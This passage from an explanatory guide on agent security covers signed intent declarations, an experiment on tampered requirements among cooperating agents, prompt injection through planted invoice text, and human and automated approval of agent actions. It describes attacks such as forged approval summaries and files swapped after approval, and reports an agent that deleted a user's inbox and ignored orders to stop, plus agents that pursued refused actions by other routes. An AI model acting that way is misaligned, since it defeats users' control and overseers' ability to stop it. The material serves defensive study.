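| AP2 | The purchase, or the conditions for one | Published specification with sample code |
| Muruaga | Permitted actions, resources and combinations | Working code, tested on synthetic benchmarks |
| Zhao and colleagues | The functions available to the agent | Proposed |
| Databricks | The purpose of the session | Company product |
| CaMeL | The sequence of tool calls and the permitted flow of data | Research system |

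### An experiment with signed requirements

In *Signed but Not Safe* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested what signing contributes when several agents share a job. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before running any model. They added models and experiments after seeing the first results, but fixed the plan for each before running it.

In this system, an agent called the orchestrator reads the user's request and writes instructions for the others. Two worker agents each propose part of a decision, and a fourth agent, the merger, combines their proposals. The 48 tasks involved IT access, financial approvals and the registration of new suppliers at fictional companies. In each task, the agents had to choose values for three settings that met two requirements. The request also contained preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule.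 Every setting had a limited set of whole-number values, so code could determine exactly whether a decision was correct.

The researchers compared several ways of handing over the requirements. The simplest were plain text and a list in JSON, a common data format. In a third version, a language model checked the final decision against the JSON list. The others used a *manifest*, which pairs each requirement, quoted word for word from the request, with a condition that code can evaluate. In the invoice case, the quote might be "no more than 2,400 euros" and the condition amount ≤ 2400.

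Code removed any condition whose quote didn't appear in the request, then checked the final decision against the rest. If the decision broke one, the merger got one chance to correct it. If that failed, the system refused to act. The researchers tested this manifest with and without a signature. They also tested a signed manifest built from the correct requirements, which shows how the system performs when the orchestrator drafts the manifest without mistakes.

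They ran each version on every task without an attack and under four other conditions. In the first, another model shortened the handoff before it reached the other agents, which can lose requirements by accident. In the second, an attacker rewrote a requirement in the handoff. In the third, a worker received a tool result stating that the user had revised a requirement. In the fourth, the merger received a tool result stating that the requirement was optional. The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement when all the agents ran on Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often it made a correct decision when there was no attack.

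| Handoff | No attack | Shortened | Rewritten on the way | Worker misled | Merger misled | Correct, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 37.5% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 43.8% |
| JSON, checked by a model | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% | 47.9% |
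| Signed manifest | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| Signed manifest with correct requirements | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.4% |

Across the three attacks, signed manifests reduced the share of bad decisions from 69.4% with plain JSON to 9.0%. The signature made a large difference only when an attacker rewrote a requirement in transit. The unsigned system checked the decision against the attacker's version and usually approved it, while the signed system detected every change. Chen and colleagues treat this detection as a sanity check rather than a discovery, because a signature guarantees it. The signed system refused to act in 97.9% of the runs with a rewritten requirement and completed none of them correctly, so an attacker who can alter messages between agents can still stop the work.

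When the attacker misled a worker or the merger, the signed and unsigned manifests did equally well because the manifest had arrived intact. In those runs, the merger's first decision broke a requirement 61 times. The code check flagged 78.7% of these decisions, while a language model given the same information flagged 59.0%. The language model also raised many more false alarms on correct decisions. A stronger model or a better prompt might narrow the gap, but the researchers didn't test either.

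Even without an attack, the signed manifest cut bad decisions from 56.2% to 14.6%. Most of the avoided bad decisions became refusals, since the share of correct decisions was the same with plain JSON and signed manifests.

Without an attack, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b broke a requirement more often with signed manifests (11.1% and 16.7% of runs) than with plain JSON (2.8% and 8.3%). For gpt-oss-20b, the code was enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had extracted incorrectly. This orchestrator also failed to produce a usable manifest in 8 of 36 tasks. Signing still prevented every bad decision when an attacker rewrote a requirement in transit. Protection from tampering is therefore the main reason to sign for models that rarely lose requirements on their own.

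### A valid signature on the wrong list

When the researchers supplied the correct requirements (last row of the table), no bad decision got through, so the remaining errors must have entered while the orchestrator was drafting the manifest. Without an attack, only 80.9% of Qwen3-8B's manifests correctly included the requirement that the attacks targeted. The model also recorded many preferences as mandatory, which could make the system reject good decisions. All these manifests had valid signatures, including the incomplete ones.

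Chen and colleagues then attacked the drafting step directly by adding one line to the text that the orchestrator read along with the request. Depending on the version, the line withdrew the target requirement, rewrote it or contained an instruction to leave it out.

| Model | Bad decisions with a signed manifest, no attack | With the added line | With the added line and an extra check before signing | Ordinary requests refused by the extra check |
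|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

Every bad decision under this attack came from a manifest that was already wrong when the system signed it. The check for word-for-word quotes didn't help, because the text the code searched included the attacker's line. The researchers later replayed the signature checks with a different signature scheme, and the corrupted manifests still passed.

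The extra check in the table looks for sentences in the request that contain words like "must" or "only" and refuses to sign if the manifest omits any of these sentences. It also checks whether each item marked as mandatory comes from such a sentence. Across the three models, it blocked all 76 bad decisions that the added line had caused or failed to prevent. A check that refused at random, equally often, would have missed about 57 of them.

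These results are a best case, because the researchers drew part of the check's word list from the attacks themselves. A reworded attack might avoid those words. An attacker could also change the condition but not the quote, so that "no more than 2,400 euros" appears next to amount ≤ 24000. The check wouldn't detect this if 24,000 were an allowed value.

With Qwen3-8B, the check refused 22 ordinary requests, but only four of them would otherwise have ended in a correct decision. Seven would have ended in a bad decision, and in the other eleven the system would have failed or refused to act anyway.

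The office agent would face the same problem if the user forwarded the invoice with the words "please pay this". A model that drafts the declaration from the whole message also reads the planted sentence and may copy the thief's account into the account field. The gateway would then approve the payment because it matches the declaration.

The safest remedy is to keep the invoice away from the model that drafts the declaration. That model can work from the user's words, while code fetches the account from the supplier register. The register then has to be reliable. If the code fetched the account from the agent's memory instead, the false note from March would end up in the declaration signed in June. Chen and colleagues recommend extracting requirements only from authenticated user input, or having the user confirm the list before the system signs it. They evaluated their extra check on recorded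 runs, so they didn't test whether separating the user's words from forwarded text would have prevented the orchestrator's mistake.

CaMeL also depends on correct drafting, because it carries out whatever plan it derives from the request. Chen and colleagues note that a misread request counts in CaMeL as a loss of usefulness, whereas they count drafting errors as a separate risk. The distinction may matter little to users, since either kind of error can send their money to the wrong place.

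### Vague requests and changes of plan

Users rarely state all the limits they have in mind. McGuinness, in *Authorization Is the Other Half of Executable Intent*, gives the example of an agent asked to resolve a customer's billing dispute. The agent doesn't need payroll records or other customers' data, but the user never said so. McGuinness proposes turning the request into a structured statement before the agent acts. The statement lists the goal; the relevant account, invoices and support ticket; and constraints such as read-only access to everything except the ticket.

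Code can enforce read-only access and check whether a record belongs to the right customer, but it can't easily tell whether the agent has resolved a dispute. A declaration should therefore put as much as possible into fields that code can compare. The written goal is mainly useful to people and monitors.

Even a vague request can produce a useful declaration. Suppose the user asks the office agent to "sort out this month's invoices". The platform can't know which invoices will arrive or their amounts, but it can limit payments to suppliers in the register, require that they go to the accounts on file and set a maximum total of 20,000 euros. These limits would still block a payment to the thief's account. They wouldn't stop the agent from paying an inflated invoice from a real supplier, as long as the total stayed within the maximum.

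Legitimate changes require a new declaration. If the supplier really has changed banks, the gateway will refuse the correct payment just as it refuses the theft. The user then has to confirm the new account with the supplier and authorise it, and the platform has to cancel the old declaration so that the agent can't use both. The platform has to receive the change directly from the user, because planted text in the agent's context can imitate a user's message.

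Some changes are safe to accept automatically. According to Muruaga, Progent, another system for limiting what agents can do, applies a proposed rule change at once if it only narrows the agent's permissions, but requires explicit approval if it widens them. For the office agent, lowering the limit from 2,400 to 2,000 euros could be automatic, while adding an account would need the user's approval.

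AP2 handles unexpected situations similarly. If a merchant can't tell whether a purchase meets the user's conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket. This keeps a person in charge of exceptions, but tasks that change often will interrupt the user often. An operator can reduce the interruptions by writing looser limits, but these also let an attacker do more.

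### Choices that no field captures

Suppose the user asks the agent to choose the best of three office-chair suppliers and spend at most 5,000 euros. All three are in the register, so the declaration allows a payment to any of them. One supplier's quote contains a planted claim that independent tests rated its chairs the most durable. The agent relies on the claim and orders from that supplier. The payment goes to the correct account, the amount is within the limit and the signature is valid.

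This is a failure of judgement integrity, since the planted claim changed the agent's decision without making it do anything the user had ruled out. Qu and colleagues give a similar example, in which planted product reviews lead a shopping agent to a poor purchase. Payment mandates have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues cite a study of AP2 in which text in product descriptions led agents to assemble baskets that the user hadn't intended but that still carried valid signatures.

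An operator can turn part of such a choice into a rule. For example, the declaration could require the lowest total price among chairs with a five-year guarantee, and code could compare the three quotes. This stops the durability claim from affecting the choice, but it also stops the agent from considering comfort or a supplier's record of late deliveries. If the user wants the agent to weigh these, the declaration has to leave the choice open. The agent's reasoning may then mention the planted claim, and a monitor or auditor could check it, but the gateway can't because the declaration has no field to compare the claim with.

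## Human approval before consequential actions

A signed declaration can't settle a choice like the one between three chair suppliers, and it blocks a legitimate payment when a supplier really has changed banks. Somebody has to decide in these cases, and operators usually involve a person through an approval gate, which holds an action until someone permits it. A gate would give the office agent's user a last chance to stop the theft, but only if the approval screen shows what is wrong and the user still reads such screens.

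### Where to put the gate

An agent does harm when it makes a change that is hard to reverse, or gains the power to make one later. Reading a document such as an invoice rarely does harm by itself.

| Action | Why it should wait | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The operator may never recover the money | Paying an account that isn't in the supplier register |
| Deletion | There may be no backup | Erasing the emails about an invoice |
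| Message to an outsider | Nobody can take back information once it has gone out | Emailing the supplier register to a stranger |
| New permission | Later actions may no longer reach a gate | Gaining the right to edit the register |
| Change to the goal | Every later check will use the new goal | Replacing the account in the signed declaration |

New permissions and changed goals are easy to overlook because no money or data leaves the company at that moment.

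If the operator uses signed declarations, the gateway can let matching payments through and hold only the exceptions. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes that each mandate name the person responsible for actions outside it. When the agent proposes such an action, it must halt, and the system sends that person the action, the reasons for it and links to the evidence. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no tests of it. In the invoice case, the links would be more useful than the reasons, because a planted sentence may have influenced the reasons.

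Two actions of the same type can also carry very different risks. Moving an email to the bin is easy to reverse, while erasing it from the server is not. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, therefore recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo the action.

The approval gate has to be part of the software that carries out the action, because the model may not follow an instruction to wait for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and ignored her when she told it to stop. For the office agent, the payment tool should not run until a person approves the payment.

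A refusal can also fail because the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit set by those refusals. If the user refuses a payment to the thief's account, the gateway should block that account for the rest of the run, whichever tool the agent tries next.

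### Two screens for one payment

Suppose the office agent has read the doctored invoice and calls the payment tool with the thief's account. The table compares two screens the user might see.

| | Screen that repeats the agent's explanation | Screen built from records |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Pay the supplier's invoice" | Pay 2,400 euros to supplier 118 |
| Target | "The supplier's current account" | Account ending in 9142 |
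| Difference from the request | Not shown | You asked for the account on file, which ends in 3007 |
| Source of the change | "The supplier has changed banks" | The number appears in the invoice, but not in the register or your messages |
| Choices | Approve or refuse | Pay 3007, hold the payment while you phone the supplier, or refuse |

The agent's explanation may be sincere, but it gives the user no reason to doubt the payment. On the other screen, code fills in every entry from the payment call, the user's request, the register and a text search of the log. The change could still be genuine, so the user has to phone the number in the register to check, because a thief may have put a false number on the invoice.

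*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. In one example, the user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

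They gave 80 volunteers one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| With the exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| With the user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
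| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's rule verbatim and the exact action, then states the combined effect in a sentence or two: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would pass them to the auditor. Each claim links to the log entries that support it. The screen never calls the action a violation, so the user decides whether it is one.

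Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Arranging them better may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the arranged screen did no better than the log, with 7 of 30 unsafe requests approved on each. People using the last screen also approved almost a quarter of all unsafe requests. Half of the requests in the test were unsafe, and people may well do worse when only one in a thousand is.

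### Consent Integrity

A good layout doesn't protect the user if the agent can forge what the approval dialog displays. In many coding agents, the dialog contains a summary that the agent wrote. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this, called Lies-in-the-Loop. A hijacked agent might ask for permission to "apply the recommended editor settings" while the command downloads and runs an attacker's program. Other versions push the dangerous part out of view with harmless text, or replace the action after the user has approved it.

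These dialogs lack a property that Weng named *Consent Integrity* in June 2026. It adapts a rule for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires the document on the screen to match the one that the person signs. Some devices for authorising bank payments or cryptocurrency transfers follow this rule by sending the transaction details straight to their own display, where a virus on the owner's computer can't alter them.

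Weng sets four conditions for human approval of an agent's action. A trusted program must describe the action from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it. The description must include every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or what the command will destroy, including any that an attacker has disguised. It must reach the user through a channel where the agent can't display anything or respond. The user's consent must cover only the action described.

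The second condition is much harder to meet for agents than for signatures. A person signing a contract can read it, but a coding agent's action may be a line of encoded characters or a short command that runs a script stored elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a standard command for removing temporary files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so it can clear out temporary files in one folder and destroy the source code and its history in another. Even an accurate approval screen would look the same in both cases if it showed only the command.

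No program can work out what every command will do. Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee that the trusted program will report what it can establish and mark the rest as uninspectable. The user may then have to approve a command that nobody can explain, but the screen won't present it as safe.

Weng built a prototype of the part that analyses commands and tested it on two public collections. The first contains ways to misuse ordinary programs. The prototype let 10.0% of 1,330 such commands through without a warning, all of them run by programs on its list of trusted tools. The second contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce needless warnings but let more attacks through. These results cover only the analysis, because the prototype doesn't include the protected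 channel or the interception that would stop an agent from acting without asking.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, avoids some of this difficulty by running the command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, executes the command with the network switched off, and reports which files it changed and which connections it attempted. A language model compares this report with the user's task, and if it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. On a benchmark where the harm was hidden inside tools with innocent names, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. A person could read the same report, but the method can't test a bank transfer, because restoring a snapshot doesn't return the money.

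A payment call is easy to read because it has only a payee, an account and an amount. But a screen that shows "2,400 euros to the account ending in 9142" could meet all four of Weng's conditions and still lead to the theft, because few users know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. Weng acknowledges that the property guarantees an accurate display, not that the user will understand it. A separate check has to compare the account with the one on file.

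### Approving one exact action, once

There is usually a short gap between a user approving a payment and the payment going through, and a hijacked agent can act in that gap. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) presents a system in which one component proposes an action, another approves it and a third carries it out. Tests exposed two mistakes in how earlier versions of the system handled approvals.

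In the first version, an approval covered a statement of what the agent intended to do. The system checked whether this statement had changed, but not whether the file it was about to run had. An agent could therefore get approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and run the new version. In two of seven such tests, the replacement deleted a decoy file. After Jing made the system compare the file's exact contents with the approved ones just before running it, none of the seven replacements ran.

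The other mistake was that an approval stayed valid after use. Other checks happened to stop 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. When each approval was limited to a single use, the system blocked all of these attempts.

Both rules fit in one line. If H is a hash function, b₀ the action that the user approved and b the action about to run, the system should proceed only if

H(b) = H(b₀) ∧ the approval is unused

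For the office agent, b₀ has to contain everything that affects where the money goes, including the payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number. If the approval covered only "the supplier's invoice", the agent could change the account afterwards. The second rule is still needed when the approval covers the exact payment, because without it the agent could make the same payment twice.

The component that makes the payment should also record that the approval has been used. If a separate program is responsible for this and crashes before recording it, the approval remains open. Jing's system also treats silence as a refusal, so an agent can't get approval by asking at midnight and waiting.

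### How carefully people read the prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests much more closely than others.

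To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

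The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the true rate may be higher. This does not explain the decline during the session as easily, and the decline fits what users report. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

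Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also miss problems in short sessions. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Of 34 people, 30 allowed a helpful-looking but unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

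Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter either. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to participants. Participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked the least. Yan didn't randomly assign everyone in it, and participants may have welcomed some of the overreaching actions as extra help, so the study is better evidence of how people use such rules than of how they would respond to a malicious agent.

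Closer review helps only if people check the right evidence. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they found the defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people felt overwhelmed by long records of an agent's steps and missed errors in them. For the invoice, the decisive evidence is the register entry, because the invoice itself shows only the thief's number, however carefully the user reads it.

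Bad advice is even harder to notice than a bad action. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV made a recruitment agent favour that candidate. Across all nine scenarios, only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts often did worse, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and take little effort to check. In the office chair example, the approval screen could state that the durability claim comes only from the supplier's own quote.

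### People or automated review

These results make human approval look like a poor safeguard. Wang, Li and Tian (May 2026) nevertheless argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people should stay at the centre of agent security. They observe that an automated reviewer has to judge an action against the user's request, and requests are imprecise. Only the user knows some of the missing information, so a more capable model can't supply it. If the reviewer is itself a language model, the same planted text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. A rule or an approval that comes directly from the user avoids the need to guess what the user wants.

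They also appeal to industry practice. Of 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent worked, and none relied on a model alone to check actions against the user's intent. This argument has since become weaker, because in August Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

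Wang and colleagues accept that constant prompts wear people out. They compare the problem to browsers' security warnings, which users widely ignored until designers made them simpler and rarer. They would let software handle low-risk actions and help users write rules, but leave final decisions to the user. Current products don't make this easy. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers they can't inspect or control.

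The strongest evidence for automated review is Anthropic's experiment. Its automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were obviously dangerous. In a harder test with attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. It missed 17% of the real unauthorised actions described earlier.

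Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so auto mode had little to prevent in this test. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about the value of a reviewer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automated review.

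Automated reviewers do far worse when the user hasn't stated the limits of a task. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded three products on tasks like deleting old files, where the agent was supposed to touch only the user's own files. The reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the task's limits. For 132 of 143 such actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit.

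The researchers then submitted the same actions again, after adding a sentence to each request that stated which objects the agent could change.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A stronger model, by contrast, didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code made fewer errors with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to give a verdict and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The samples are small. The added sentences also contained the exact rules the researchers used for grading, so ordinary users would probably write less helpful ones.

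These results support Wang and colleagues on one important point, that a reviewer can't enforce a limit nobody has told it about. But they also suggest asking the user for that limit before the run instead of interrupting them at every step. The users who reject 39% of Claude's plans seem to pay attention at that stage. They need to write a limit for the task at hand, such as "only my own files", whereas Yan's participants wrote general rules for categories of action and mostly postponed the decision.

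In the invoice case, the user did state the limit by asking for payment to the account on file. A reviewer like Claude Code's could still miss the theft because it doesn't receive tool results. It would receive the payment to the account ending in 9142, but not the register entry showing the account ending in 3007. Anthropic accepts this weakness because withholding tool results keeps planted text away from the reviewer. For payments, an operator can fix it by having code look up the account on file and add it to the reviewer's input, although having the code compare the two account numbers directly is simpler and more reliable.

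People then decide the cases that neither code nor a model can settle. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that traces where each file came from and blocks an action if it breaks the user's rules or the record is incomplete. With one agent, it cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120 without asking anyone for approval. But when some records were missing, it also blocked much legitimate work. The researchers suggest sending those uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. Auto mode likewise returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

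For the office agent, the gateway could pay accounts on file automatically and ask the user only about new ones. If that happens twice a month, the user can spend five minutes on each request and check it with a phone call. The operator can also use Anthropic's method and occasionally show a fake request with a wrong account, to test whether the person approving payments would catch a real one.

### The duty of human oversight

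European law will require human oversight of some agents. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking, which the article calls automation bias.

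The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement is that two people must normally confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features before anyone acts on it. Like the logging duties described earlier, the article doesn't apply yet and may never cover an agent that pays invoices. An operator who has to comply might find it hard to call an approval gate effective if its users approve 97% of requests and miss most of the dangerous ones.
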